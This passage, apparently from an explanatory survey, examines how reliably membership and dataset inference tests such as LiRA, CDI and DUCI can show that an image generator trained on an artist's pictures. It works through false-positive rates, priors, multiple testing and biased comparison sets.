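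An expert whose reconstructed training set was missing many pictures similar to the photographer's would face the same problem. One who removed only the disputed picture might do much better. When two OLMo runs differed only in data order, their scores on a document neither had trained on typically differed by about a third of the average effect of training on a document. Banaei and colleagues did not test removing one document at a time, and image generators may behave differently.

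### When the disputed model is a cheap fine-tune

The argument is much weaker for a small fine-tuned model. Zhang and colleagues direct it at large commercial models and accept that membership tests are sound when the tester can repeat the training with and without the data. If someone has fine-tuned a public version of Stable Diffusion on an artist's work, an expert can download the same base model and come close to repeating the fine-tuning with and without that work.

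In the invented example of the market picture, fine-tuning lowered the loss by 10%. To find out how often such a drop would happen by chance, the expert could fine-tune the base model 300 times on other pictures and measure the drop on the market picture each time. If the loss never fell by as much as 10%, the false-positive rate for that picture would probably be below 1%. Each DreamBooth model costs under a dollar, so all 300 would cost less than $300.

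The expert would still have to guess the training settings and the other pictures in the training set. If those pictures might include similar works by the same artist, which could also have lowered the loss, the expert could run the simulation with and without them. The expert could also vary the number of training steps, then report the highest false-positive rate that any reasonable set-up produced. The defendant could then dispute specific assumptions, but might have to disclose the real settings to do so.

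The expert also needs to use the same base model as the defendant. At a false-positive rate of 1%, Cha and colleagues identified 13% of members in the Pokémon pictures with Stable Diffusion 2.1 as the base, about half as many as with version 1.4. They changed some of the test's settings between models, so the base may not explain the whole difference, but a rate measured on one of these models can't safely be applied to another.

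### When "more likely than not" is enough

Zhang and colleagues ask whether a membership test can give convincing proof, which they say requires a demonstrably low false-positive rate. But a copyright claim is normally a civil case, in which the claimant only has to show that her version of the facts is more likely than not. She can also combine a test result with other evidence, such as a crawler's visits to her website. A test with a 10% false-positive rate could therefore still help her somewhat.

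Even under the lower standard, the photographer needs to know roughly what the false-positive rate is. A positive result favours membership by a factor of the true-positive rate divided by the false-positive rate. For SD-MIA's best result on matched web images, that is 16.7% divided by 5%, or about 3.3. If the false-positive rate for her picture were really 17%, the ratio would be about 1 and the result would be worthless as evidence. She could not rule out an error of that size, because Rezaei and Liu's rates varied so much between groups of pictures.

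A stronger test leaves much more room for error. Joseph and Hoshen's base-checkpoint test found 96.6% of members on MS-COCO with two queries, at a false-positive rate of 1%. If the real rate for a disputed picture were 20 times as high, a positive result would still be almost five times as likely for a member as for a non-member. The civil standard therefore helps an artist most in disputes over fine-tuned models, where the false-positive rate is also easiest to estimate. It does little for a photographer whose pictures went into pretraining. (Whether a judge will admit a test with an unknown error rate at all is a separate question.)

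### Calibrating with neighbouring images

Two of the position paper's four authors have since helped to develop a test that needs no reference models. Rita, Zhang and Tramèr (2026), in *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors*, start from the offline version of LiRA, which compares the target model's score on a picture with the scores that many OUT models give it. They replace those scores with the target model's own scores on similar pictures:

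$$\hat\mu_{\text{out}}=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}s(f,\tilde x_j),\qquad \hat\sigma^2_{\text{out}}=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(s(f,\tilde x_j)-\hat\mu_{\text{out}}\big)^2$$

Here *s* is the score, *f* is the target model and the *x̃<sub>j</sub>* are the neighbours. The rest works as in offline LiRA. The neighbours can be similar pictures from a collection of known non-members, or variations that the tester makes by adding noise to the picture and using Stable Diffusion to remove the noise.

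The method assumes that the score changes smoothly between similar pictures, so the score on a close non-member is about what an OUT model would give the picture itself. These neighbours must also be at the right distance. If they are too different, their scores indicate little about how difficult the picture is. If they are too similar and the model did train on the picture, they will score like members and the test will miss it. The best distance varies from picture to picture, and Rita and colleagues found no reliable way to choose it in advance.

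In experiments, the neighbour test came fairly close to LiRA. On ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers, its best version found 85% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 97% for LiRA and 23% for an earlier method without reference models. On CINIC-10, the figures were 79%, 91% and 23%. When the classifiers used a training method designed to protect privacy, the neighbour test found only 2.5% of CIFAR-10 members, compared with 12% for LiRA.

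The test conditions favoured the method. Rita and colleagues deliberately gave the test pictures wrong labels so that the models would memorise them, and they reported the best result from a range of settings for the generated neighbours. The best version of the method also scores the neighbours on a copy of the model saved early in training, which an outsider rarely has. All the target models were small classifiers, so the method's performance on image generators is unknown.

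Rita and colleagues designed the test for privacy audits, and it does not solve the problem in the position paper. They could set the threshold for a false-positive rate of 0.1% because they had trained 64 models and knew which pictures each had used. With a commercial model, the tester would again have to test many pictures on one model instead of one picture on many models. In the "bad" model example, the neighbours would all have a loss of 1 and the photographer's picture would have a loss of 0 half the time, so the test would wrongly flag it just as often. The smoothness assumption excludes this case, but a tester with a single model can check that assumption only on pictures other than the disputed one.

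The neighbours could still help with the false alarms that Rezaei and Liu describe. If the model has a low loss on an unpublished picture only because the developer trained on others from the same shoot, it will probably have a low loss on the shoot's other unpublished frames too. Using those frames as neighbours would make the picture look less exceptional.

### Images that the model generated

Using Stable Diffusion to make the neighbours could cause trouble if it is also the target, because a generator's own output can look like its training data. Zhao, Meintz and colleagues (2026), in *MGI*, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 2,500 MS-COCO photographs and then generated new images with it. At a false-positive rate of 1%, CLiD distinguished 36% of the training photographs and 88% of the generated images from ordinary non-members, so the generated images looked more like members than the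 real members did. When the generated images served as the non-members, CLiD identified none of the training photographs at the same false-positive rate.

This is probably because training images and generated images both fit the model well. Training makes the model better at predicting its training images, and generation produces images that already match its predictions. A test that measures this fit will therefore tend to flag both.

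Reference models do not fully solve this. Zhao and colleagues also tested VAR and RAR, two generators that build an image piece by piece instead of removing noise. They fine-tuned each model on images generated by its original version, then ran LiRA with five reference models. At a false-positive rate of 1%, LiRA found 99% of the training images for VAR and 94% for RAR when the non-members were other images generated by the original version. When the non-members were generated by the fine-tuned model, LiRA found only 50% for VAR and 18% for RAR.

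An illustrator who used the disputed generator to make backgrounds or try out ideas could get false positives on her own finished work. A photograph straight from a camera doesn't carry this risk. Generated images can also contaminate the comparison set. If a tester collects recent web pictures as non-members and some of them came from the target model, their high scores will raise the threshold and cause the test to miss pictures that the developer did train on.

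Zhao and colleagues propose filtering out generated images before running the membership test. Their filter for diffusion models uses the autoencoder, the part of the generator that compresses images and turns the compressed versions back into pictures. An image from the generator has already come out of the autoencoder, so passing it through again changes it little, while a photograph loses more detail. To allow for the fact that some pictures are harder to compress than others, the filter divides the change on the first pass by the change on a second:

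$$\rho(x)=\frac{\lVert x-A(x)\rVert^2}{\lVert A(x)-A(A(x))\rVert^2}$$

Here *A(x)* is the picture after one pass through the autoencoder. A low value suggests that the generator made the picture. On the fine-tuned Stable Diffusion model, the filter separated more than 99% of training photographs from generated images at a false-positive rate of 1%. On 169 training images that RAR could reproduce almost exactly, a version of the filter for that generator distinguished 93.5% of the originals from their copies at a false-positive rate of 5%, while the best of the three existing tests distinguished 3%. The photographer's expert could use the filter with Stable Diffusion, whose autoencoder is public, but not with Midjourney.

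## How likely is it that a flagged image was really used?

Suppose a test with a false-positive rate of 1% flags one of the photographer's pictures. That rate means the test flags 1% of the pictures the developer did not use, not that there is a 99% chance the developer used this one. The share of flagged pictures that the developer did use is the positive predictive value (PPV), which can be close to 0% or close to 100% for the same false-positive rate.

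The positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged images that were really used, depends on what share of the tested images are members. *Towards more accurate and useful data anonymity vulnerability measures* (2024) describes ignoring this as the base-rate error and gives examples from well-known papers on membership tests. Researchers usually evaluate a test on equal numbers of members and non-members, but non-members are far more common in almost any realistic setting.

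### From error rates to a probability

If the developer trained on 100 of 10,000 pictures, the prior is 1%. LiRA's best result on small diffusion models was a true-positive rate of 44% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. At those rates, it would flag 44 of the 100 training pictures and about ten of the other 9,900, so about 82% of the flagged pictures would be training pictures. If the developer had trained on half of the 10,000 pictures, LiRA would flag 2,200 training pictures and five others, so 99.8% of the flagged pictures would be training pictures.

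For a prior *p*, the same calculation is

$$\mathrm{PPV}=\frac{p\cdot\mathrm{TPR}}{p\cdot\mathrm{TPR}+(1-p)\cdot\mathrm{FPR}}$$

*Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of a test that flags about 99% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%. Its "membership advantage", the difference between the two rates, is 0.98 out of a possible 1. But if there are 100 non-members for every member, a flagged image is about as likely to be a non-member as a member.

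An error in the false-positive rate matters most when the prior is low. If LiRA's actual rate in the first example were 1% instead of 0.1%, it would flag 99 non-members along with the 44 members, and the PPV would fall from 82% to 31%. At a prior of 50%, the same error would lower the PPV only from 99.8% to 98%. Outsiders have no sure way to measure the rate for a commercial model, so a tenfold error is plausible.

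### The weight of a flag

The formula is simpler in terms of odds, the probability that the developer used the picture divided by the probability that it did not:

$$\text{odds after the flag}=\text{odds before}\times\frac{\mathrm{TPR}}{\mathrm{FPR}}$$

If LiRA finds 44% of training images at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a flag makes the odds that an image was used in training 440 times as high. Several tests on the original Stable Diffusion found only about 2% of training images at a false-positive rate of 1%. A flag from a test with those rates doubles the odds, which would raise a probability of 1% to about 2%, or one of 50% to 67%.

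The weight of a bare "flagged" result is the TPR divided by the FPR, whereas the LiRA score depends on the exact loss. For the invented market picture from earlier, a threshold that flags 1% of OUT models would flag any loss below about 0.111. About 57% of IN models would have such a loss, so a flag multiplies the odds by 57. But the LiRA score is only about 15 for a loss right at the threshold, 43 for the target's actual loss of 0.109, and above 500 for a loss of 0.105. The flag gives all of these losses the same weight, which is an average over the scores that pass the threshold.

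If the bell curves are accurate, the score is better evidence than the flag because it takes into account how far the loss is past the threshold. However, a very high score relies on the fitted tail of the OUT curve. The tester can check the weight of a flag more directly, by counting how many known members and non-members the test flags.

### Choosing a prior

The prior should reflect everything known about the picture apart from the test result. Jayaraman and colleagues argue that a prior of 50% is usually unrealistic. In their example, a model is trained on data from patients a hospital admitted during an epidemic. The non-members are everyone else in the city, so a person picked at random is very unlikely to be a member.

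For a picture posted on a widely scraped site, the prior could be fairly high. If the target is Stable Diffusion and LAION's public index lists the picture, a prior of 90% might be reasonable, because the main doubts are whether the link worked when the developer downloaded the images and whether a filter removed the picture. Midjourney publishes no such index, so the photographer would have to rely on evidence such as a crawler's visit to her site, and the two sides could reasonably disagree about whether the prior was 10% or 50%.

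If a creator never posted a picture online, the prior probability that it was used in training should be close to zero, but a client might have posted a copy. If the prior is one in a million, even a flag that multiplies the odds by 440 raises the probability to only about 0.04%, so the flag is much more likely to be a false positive.

Jebreel and Sánchez recommend considering several plausible priors when the true one is unknown. The table shows the PPV for four combinations of error rates:

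| Test result | Weight of a flag | PPV at 1% prior | At 10% | At 50% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPR 44%, FPR 0.1% (LiRA on small diffusion models) | 440 | 82% | 98% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |
| TPR 44%, FPR 1% | 44 | 31% | 83% | 98% | 99.7% |
| TPR 16.7%, FPR 5% (SD-MIA's best on matched web images) | 3.3 | 3% | 27% | 77% | 97% |
| TPR 2%, FPR 1% | 2 | 2% | 18% | 67% | 95% |

The last two tests have a high PPV at a prior of 90%, mainly because the prior is high. If the photographer can already show that her picture is in LAION's index, a flag from SD-MIA adds only seven percentage points to the probability that it was used.

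Banaei and colleagues calculated the PPV for their language-model experiment, in which the test flagged 3.8% of members and 1% of non-members. The PPV was 79% at a prior of 50% and 17% at a prior of 5%. At a prior of 0.2%, close to the share of the training data they had replaced, it was 0.8%, so more than 99 in 100 flagged documents would be non-members.

### Testing many pictures and reporting a few

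A test with a false-positive rate of 1% will flag about ten of the photographer's 1,000 pictures even if the developer used none of them, so showing a court only those ten would be misleading. If the developer had used half of the pictures and the test had a true-positive rate of 44%, it would flag about 225. Even at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, there is a 63% chance of at least one false alarm among the 1,000, if the errors are independent.

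The same problem arises when an expert tries several tests, noise levels or thresholds on one picture and reports only the one that flags it. The false-positive rate of a single test no longer applies, because the expert had several chances to get a false alarm. To avoid this, the expert can choose the test and threshold in advance and report every picture tested.

Statisticians also have methods for limiting the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the flagged items. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* argues that this kind of limit suits many simultaneous tests better than an average false-positive rate does. *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* uses a standard correction. The tester first gives each picture a p-value, roughly the share of known non-members that look at least as much like members.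 She then sorts the *n* pictures from the smallest p-value to the largest and adjusts the one in position *t*:

$$p_{\text{adj}}^{(t)}=\min_{m\ge t}\ \frac{n}{m}\,p^{(m)}$$

Any adjusted value above 1 counts as 1. Suppose only one of 1,000 pictures has a p-value as low as 0.0005. Multiplying 0.0005 by 1,000 gives 0.5, so on its own the picture would not pass a limit of 5%. If 20 pictures have p-values of 0.0005 or less, the multiplier is 1,000 divided by 20, or 50. Their adjusted values are then at most 0.025, and all 20 pass.

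In an experiment with LiRA on CIFAR-10 classifiers, half of the test pictures were non-members and the limit on the false discovery rate was 15%. The measured rate was 14.5%, which is within that limit but above the 7.5% bound that the method's own theorem gives for a half-and-half pool, so the theorem's assumptions probably did not hold exactly.

After a proper correction, a weak test may flag nothing. Banaei and colleagues applied a 5% limit to pools of documents, and their basic test flagged no members, even when half of the pool were members. A version that allowed for the noise in each document's score flagged about 54 of 4,832 members in the half-and-half pools, along with three non-members. When members made up 5% of the pool or less, it flagged essentially none of them.

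### What happens when the threshold comes from reference models

The PPV is only as reliable as the false-positive rate used to calculate it. Jebreel and Sánchez tested how closely LiRA's actual false-positive rate matches the intended one when the tester cannot use the target model's own members and non-members to set the threshold. They studied classifiers, not image generators, and gave the tester very favourable conditions. They trained 256 models with the same design and settings on random halves of the same data, and treated each in turn as the target. For each target, they used the median of the thresholds that gave the intended rate on the other 255 models.

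The intended false-positive rate was 0.001%. Each CIFAR-10 model had about 25,000 non-members, and 0.001% of that is a quarter of an image, so the threshold could meet this rate only by excluding every non-member. When the threshold was set on the target model itself, it excluded them all by construction, and the positive predictive value (PPV) was 100% at any prior. A real tester can't set the threshold this way without already knowing which images the model was trained on.

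The results with thresholds from the reference models depended heavily on how the models were trained. "Regularised" here means trained with the techniques against overfitting that weaken LiRA, such as altering the images more strongly and randomly switching off parts of the network. All the figures are averages over the 256 CIFAR-10 targets:

| Training and version of LiRA | TPR | Achieved FPR | PPV at 10% prior | PPV at 1% prior |
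|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original recipe | 3.99% | 0.002% | 99% | 95% |
| Regularised | 0.22% | 0.033% | 91% | 67% |
| Regularised, one standard deviation for all pictures | 0.64% | 0.002% | 97% | 80% |
| Regularised, starting from a pretrained model | 0.08% | 0.017% | 71% | 49% |

For the regularised models, the standard version of LiRA had an average false-positive rate 33 times the intended one. The rate also varied between target models, with a standard deviation of 0.466%, about 14 times the average. One model out of 256 with a rate of about 7.5% would be enough to produce that spread. The PPVs had standard deviations of 12 percentage points at the 10% prior and 35 at the 1% prior.

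The PPVs of 91% and 67% are averages of each target's PPV, so a model with hundreds of false alarms counts the same as a model with none. But a flagged picture is more likely to come from a model that produces many flags. Putting the average true- and false-positive rates into the formula gives the share of correct flags across all targets, which is about 43% at a prior of 10% and 6% at a prior of 1%. These lower figures apply to a tester who can't tell whether her target is one of the models with many false alarms. She might be able to tell by running the test on a few hundred comparable non-members, since a model with a false-positive rate of 7.5% would flag dozens of them.

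Using one standard deviation for all pictures avoided most of the problem and also found more members. Much of the unreliability therefore came from estimating a separate standard deviation for each picture, which a careful expert could avoid. Loosening the threshold to an intended false-positive rate of 0.1% did not help. The standard version then found 2.8% of members in the regularised models, but its average PPV fell to 73% at a prior of 10% and 22% at a prior of 1%.

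Jebreel and Sánchez acknowledge that large generative models may behave differently. Small diffusion models trained for thousands of passes leak much more than these classifiers, so a flag on one of them could be more reliable. But someone testing a large generator would have far fewer reference models and know much less about its training, and both make it harder to set the threshold correctly.

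### Would a repeat of the test flag the same pictures?

Jebreel and Sánchez also repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment 12 times with the same settings, changing only the random choices in training and in dividing up the data. In each run, they listed the pictures that LiRA correctly flagged on at least one of the 256 models. At the intended false-positive rate of 0.001%, about 50% of the pictures that appeared on at least one of two runs' lists appeared on both, on average. Across all 12 runs, 4,833 pictures appeared on at least one list, but only 367 (7.6%) appeared on every list. At an intended rate of 0.1%, the share on all 12 lists was 15.2%.

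The lists were less consistent when they included only pictures that LiRA never wrongly flagged within a run. Of 4,817 such pictures, 90 appeared in all 12 runs. No picture appeared in all 12 runs when Jebreel and Sánchez also required LiRA to flag it on at least half of the models trained on it.

The ranking of pictures by LiRA score was more stable. The rank correlation between two runs averaged 0.83 over all 50,000 pictures, where 1 would mean the same order. Of the 500 highest-ranked pictures in one run, about 330 were also in the top 500 of another, and most of the rest had dropped only slightly below the cutoff. LiRA is therefore more dependable for identifying the kinds of picture that models tend to memorise than for identifying particular pictures.

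These runs retrained both the target and reference models, but in a dispute the target is fixed. If LiRA flags a picture in only one run, that run's target model may really have memorised it. *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (2025) repeated each test with new random choices, which is closer to two experts testing the same model. For most tests, the number of members that every repetition found eventually fell below 10 at a false-positive rate of 0.1% and below 50 at 1%, out of 30,000 items tested. The plain loss threshold gave the same answers every time because it involves no random choices, but those answers could still be wrong.

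For some tests, combining the flags from many repetitions caught about five times as many members as a single run, at a false-positive rate of 1% per run. But it also combines the false positives. An expert who reruns a test until it flags the disputed picture makes the same mistake as one who tests 1,000 pictures and reports only the ten that were flagged. It would be better to fix the number of repetitions in advance and report how many flagged the picture.

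### What a negative result means

If the test does not flag a picture, the odds that the developer used it change by a different factor:

$$\text{odds after no flag}=\text{odds before}\times\frac{1-\mathrm{TPR}}{1-\mathrm{FPR}}$$

When LiRA detects 44% of training images at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a negative result multiplies the odds that the image was used by about 0.56, which lowers a probability of 50% to 36%. For a test that detects only 2% of training images at a false-positive rate of 1%, the factor is 0.99, and the probability falls from 50% to 49.7%. A developer could not use such a result to show that it had left the picture out.

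A negative result can be informative in a dispute over fine-tuning. The base-checkpoint test identified 96.6% of members on MS-COCO at a false-positive rate of 1%. At those rates, a negative result would lower a 50% probability that the image was used to about 3%. But the expert would have to show that the test works as well on models trained like the disputed one.

The tester may also be testing a different version of the picture from the one in the training set. Banaei and colleagues inserted the source-code versions of some scientific papers into a language model's training data. The effect they measured on text taken from the PDFs of the same papers was only about 35% as large as the effect on the source-code versions. They did not study images, but a photographer could have a similar problem if she tests her original file and the developer trained on a cropped, compressed copy.

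A training example's effect on the model also fades as training continues. In the same experiment, documents inserted early in the training stage kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) found that examples from earlier in training were harder to detect. Banaei and colleagues did not see that pattern in their finished model, because early training steps changed the weights more, which gave early documents a larger effect to begin with. An outsider who doesn't know when the model processed a picture, or how step size changed during training, cannot tell how much of the picture's effect should remain.

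A negative result is stronger evidence that an image wasn't used if the developer would probably have trained on many copies of it. Banaei and colleagues' test detected only 6% of scientific papers that the language model had been trained on once, but 79% of those it had been trained on eight times, at a false-positive rate of about 1%. The 79% figure is imprecise because it comes from only about 100 pairs of papers. At those rates, a negative result would lower a 50% probability that a paper was used to about 49% if it would have been used once, and to about 18% if it would have been used eight times. If image generators behave similarly, a negative result would be some evidence that a developer had left out a news photograph hosted by hundreds of sites, but almost none for a picture that appears only in the photographer's own portfolio.

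## Is testing a whole portfolio better than testing one picture?

A photographer who suspects that a developer scraped her website usually has hundreds of pictures there, and a crawler that collected one probably collected many. She can therefore test her portfolio as a whole instead of testing each picture separately. This kind of test, called dataset inference, scores every picture in a suspect set, here her published work, and in a comparison set that the developer cannot have used. It then checks whether the suspect set scores higher on average by more than chance would explain.

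*Dataset Inference* (Maini, Yaghini and Papernot, 2021) developed the pooled test to help a company show that a rival had copied its model. The paper showed that, for a simple linear model, tests of single items get weaker as the training set grows, while the pooled test does not. A photographer can't rely on this result because it applies to a company that has its model's whole training set, and her pictures are only a tiny part of one.

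### How weak evidence adds up

Suppose the scores follow a bell curve and members score 0.2 standard deviations higher than non-members on average. That corresponds to an AUC of 0.56, about what CLiD achieved on matched web images. Testing one picture at a time with a 1% false-positive rate would find only 1.7% of the members.

An average of many scores varies much less than a single score. If there are *n* pictures in each set and the true gap is *d* standard deviations, the expected gap between the two averages, measured against its own random variation, is

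$$z=d\sqrt{n/2}$$

With 1,000 pictures in each set, a gap of 0.2 gives a *z* of about 4.5. A 1% false-positive rate requires a *z* of only 2.33, so the test would almost always detect the training.

The formula works the same way for a gap that has nothing to do with training. Suppose the developer used none of the photographer's pictures, but her published work scores 0.1 standard deviations higher than her unpublished work because she published the cleaner compositions. This bias would hardly affect a test of single pictures, raising its false-positive rate from 1% to 1.3%. It has a much larger effect on the pooled test:

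| Pictures in each set | Chance of a positive result if the developer used them all (gap of 0.2, no bias) | Chance of a positive result if the developer used none (bias of 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18% | 5% |
| 500 | 80% | 23% |
| 1,000 | 98% | 46% |
| 5,000 | over 99.9% | 99.6% |

Adding pictures reduces random error but not bias. With 5,000 pictures in each set, the biased test would flag an innocent developer almost every time.

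### CDI

In *CDI* (Copyrighted Data Identification), a paper from the 2025 CVPR computer-vision conference, Dubiński, Kowalczuk and colleagues adapted dataset inference to diffusion models. They designed the test for legal proceedings, in which a neutral arbitrator would run it on an artist's published and unpublished work.

For each picture, CDI first takes four measurements from earlier tests. These are the denoising loss, SecMI's round-trip error, and two versions of PIA, which compares the model's noise predictions for the clean picture and a noised copy. CDI then adds three new measurements:

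- **Multiple loss** is the denoising loss at ten noise levels instead of one.
- **Gradient masking** replaces the most influential fifth of the compressed picture with random noise and measures how well the model restores it.
- **Noise optimisation** adjusts the noised picture in five steps to make the loss as low as possible, then records the final loss and the size of the adjustment.

CDI fits a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, to some of the pictures to combine these measurements into one score. It then uses the classifier to score the other pictures. By rotating the groups, CDI gets a score for every picture in both sets.

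The last step is Welch's t-test, which divides the gap between the average scores by its estimated random variation:

$$t=\frac{\bar s_P-\bar s_U}{\sqrt{\sigma_P^2/n_P+\sigma_U^2/n_U}}$$

Here *P* is the published set, *U* is the unpublished set, *s̄* is a set's average score, *σ* is the standard deviation of its scores and *n* is its size. CDI gives a positive result if the p-value is below 0.01, meaning that a gap this large would occur less than 1% of the time if the two sets differed only by chance. Dubiński and colleagues describe this as a confidence of more than 99%, but that is not the probability that the developer used the pictures, because that probability also depends on how likely such use was before the test.

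They tested CDI on eight models. The longer version of the paper, *CDI* (2024), gives details of their training, from which one can work out roughly how many passes each model made over its training pictures. In the table, "pictures needed" is the number of published pictures at which the average p-value fell below 0.01, with an equal number of unpublished ones. The last two columns show how often CDI would detect training at a false-positive rate of 1%:

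| Model | Training pictures | Passes | Pictures needed | Detection with 100 pictures | Detection with 500 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDM256 | 1.2 million | 180 | 6,000 | 8% | 19% |
| U-ViT256 | 1.2 million | 430 | 3,000 | 16% | 53% |
| DiT256 | 1.2 million | 85 | 2,000 | 29% | 85% |
| U-ViT512 | 1.2 million | 430 | 2,000 | 20% | 59% |
| DiT512 | 1.2 million | 85 | 1,000 | 29% | 85% |
| U-ViT256-Uncond | 83,000 | 3,100 | 300 | 79% | 100% |
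| U-ViT256-T2I | 83,000 | 3,100 | 200 | 92% | 100% |
| U-ViT256-T2I-Deep | 83,000 | 3,100 | 70 | 100% | 100% |

Pooling helps. On the five models trained on 1.2 million ImageNet pictures, none of the four earlier measurements detected more than 1.8% of members at a 1% false-positive rate when used on single pictures. The t-test matters too. When Dubiński and colleagues judged each set of 1,000 pictures by its highest single score instead of using a t-test, the detection rate for DiT512 was 0%, compared with 94% for CDI.

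The paper's headline figure of 70 pictures comes from a small model that made about 3,100 passes over 83,000 pictures. None of the eight models is a web-scale generator that processed each picture about once, so the number needed for Stable Diffusion is unknown. The calculation with a gap of 0.2 suggests that 1,000 pictures in each set might be enough, but only if CLiD's AUC of 0.56 on web images comes from training rather than from a small leftover difference between the benchmark's two groups.

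CDI can still work if the developer used only part of the portfolio. On some models, it gave a positive result even when 80% of the suspect set was not in the training data. But if the developer used half of the pictures, the average gap is half as large. Since *z* grows with the square root of *n*, the photographer then needs about four times as many pictures to reach the same *z*.

The creator can also use fewer unpublished pictures than published ones. With one unpublished picture for every ten published, *CDI* needed 8,000 published pictures instead of 6,000 on LDM256, and 5,000 instead of 1,000 on DiT512. But the test needs the model's noise predictions, so she could not run it on Midjourney through the website.

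A positive result applies to the collection and does not identify any particular picture. Koltermann (2025) blurred this distinction in *A new method can detect whether copyright-protected images were used*, a press release from CISPA, the German research centre where much of the work took place. Koltermann wrote that the technique "can prove whether specific images were employed in a model's training".

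Pooling also seems to help with audio generators. *Membership and Dataset Inference Attacks on Large Audio Generative Models* reports that tests of single recordings were weak, while dataset inference, which pools evidence from many recordings, succeeded.

### Does CDI give false positives?

To check for false positives, Dubiński and colleagues ran CDI with both sets made up of pictures not used in training. With 10,000 pictures in the suspect set, the average p-value was between 0.38 and 0.40 on every model, far above 0.01. They conclude that CDI is robust against false positives.

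This check reports an average p-value, which does not show how often the p-value fell below 0.01 (the false-positive rate). More importantly, both sets were random samples of the same unused pictures, so there was no bias to detect. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024), which applies the method to language models, used a similar check with two parts of the same validation set. These checks show that the statistics work when the comparison is fair, but an artist's published and unpublished pictures may differ in many ways.

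CDI's classifier could increase the effect of such a difference. It learns whatever separates the two sets, so if the published pictures are sharper and sharpness affects any of the measurements, the classifier will give them higher scores.

Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, showed how easily this kind of comparison can fail. They collected 1,400 posts by one blogger, shuffled them, and fine-tuned a language model on 450. They then ran dataset inference on two groups of posts that the model had not trained on. The test wrongly gave a positive result in all five versions of the experiment, with p-values of 0.002 or less. A classifier that used only the text could barely distinguish the groups, with an AUC between 0.52 and 0.59, so checking the sets without the model would have given little warning.

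They explain that each post has its own subject and vocabulary, and that the gap grew when they took more excerpts from each post. Pictures from one photo shoot raise the same problem because they share a subject, a place and the light. The t-test treats every picture as independent evidence. Suppose a photographer has 20 published and 20 unpublished shoots of 50 pictures each, and scores within a shoot have a correlation of 0.1. Each set of 1,000 pictures then carries only as much information as about 170 independent ones. The t-test would have a false-positive rate of about 17% instead of 1%, even if she had chosen at random which shoots to publish. Her expert should therefore treat the shoot, not the picture, as the unit of evidence.

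Comparison sets that look natural can also produce wrong results. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested whether language models had trained on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Many benchmarks have a training part and a test part, so they used the test part as the comparison set. For two benchmarks, dataset inference wrongly indicated that all three sizes of the OLMo 2 model had trained on the training part. Zarzecki and colleagues suggest this happened because the two parts differed in difficulty, style or construction. Across all their experiments with three pooled methods, only 201 of 335 results were correct.

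### What can an artist use for comparison?

Dubiński and colleagues suggest using an artist's unpublished work, or the sketches for her published work, for comparison. Sketches would be a poor choice for most illustrators, because a pencil drawing on white paper differs so much from the finished painting that a model's loss on the two would differ whether or not it trained on the painting.

A photographer's outtakes are a closer match, because they show the same subjects in the same light. But she probably published the best frames, which may be easier to denoise. Outtakes can also make training harder to detect, because a model that trained on a published frame may have a lower loss on a nearly identical outtake too.

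Finished work she never published, such as a private commission, avoids the bias towards better frames, though it may show different subjects. She also has to be sure the client never put it online. Work she made after the developer released the model cannot have been in its training data, but her camera, editing software and interests may have changed by then.

The files can also differ, because a picture she downloads from her own website has been resized and compressed, while an outtake on her hard drive has not. She should export both sets from the original files with the same settings.

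To get the best comparison set, a photographer could randomly choose a few publishable frames from each shoot and keep them offline when she publishes the rest. If the developer then used none of her work, the published and withheld frames would differ only by chance, apart from any effect that publication had on other people's pictures. Few artists have done this, and it can't help with work that is already online.

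An expert can also run the same test on a generator whose training ended before the photographer took any of the pictures. A positive result could not come from training on them, so it would show that the sets differ in some other way. A negative result would be reassuring but not conclusive, because the disputed generator might respond differently to the same pictures.

A court should also consider who chose the comparison set. Zhao and colleagues point out that an author could deliberately supply a mismatched set to produce a false accusation. An arbitrator could reduce that risk by asking for the artist's whole archive and choosing the pictures independently.

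### How much of the portfolio was used?

A developer may have used 900 of the photographer's 1,000 pictures or only 20. The difference could matter legally, since American fair-use law considers the amount used. Tong, Ye and colleagues found in *How Much of My Dataset Did You Use?* (2025) that yes-or-no tests become erratic when a developer uses part of a collection. A test might come back positive when the developer used 50% of the collection but negative when it used 60%.

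Their method, Dataset Usage Cardinality Inference (DUCI), starts with a membership test on each picture. It then corrects the share of flagged pictures for the test's known errors:

$$\hat p=\frac{\text{share flagged}-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}$$

Suppose a test with a true-positive rate of 44% and a false-positive rate of 1% flags 225 of the 1,000 pictures in a portfolio. The estimated share of the portfolio used in training is (0.225 − 0.01) / (0.44 − 0.01), or 50%, although the test flagged only 22.5% of the pictures.

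To measure the two error rates, the tester trains reference models on random halves of the collection. Tong and colleagues used the RMIA test on image classifiers and got useful estimates with even one reference model. Across true shares from 0% to 100%, the largest average error was between 5 and 18 percentage points with one reference model and between 2 and 11 with eight, depending on the classifier and the images. When the developer favoured particular kinds of picture instead of choosing at random, the error on one classifier rose from about 6 points to 11. This could matter for image generators, because developers often filter pictures by visual appeal.

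Tong and colleagues did not test DUCI on image generators, where training even one reference model can be very expensive. DUCI would also be fragile with the weak tests available for web-scale models, because it divides by the difference between the true-positive and false-positive rates. With SD-MIA's best rates of 16.7% and 5%, that difference is only 0.117. If the developer used none of the photographer's 1,000 pictures but the real false-positive rate on them was 6%, DUCI would estimate that the developer had used about 85 of them.

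### Replacing the unused set with paraphrases

In June 2026 Łapacz and colleagues introduced Negative Unlabeled Dataset Usage Inference (NU-DUI), which needs neither reference models nor unused pictures. It makes its own comparison set by paraphrasing the suspect pictures. An image generator partly covers each picture with noise and produces a new one from it, keeping the general content but changing the details. Since the new pictures did not exist before the test, they can serve as non-members.

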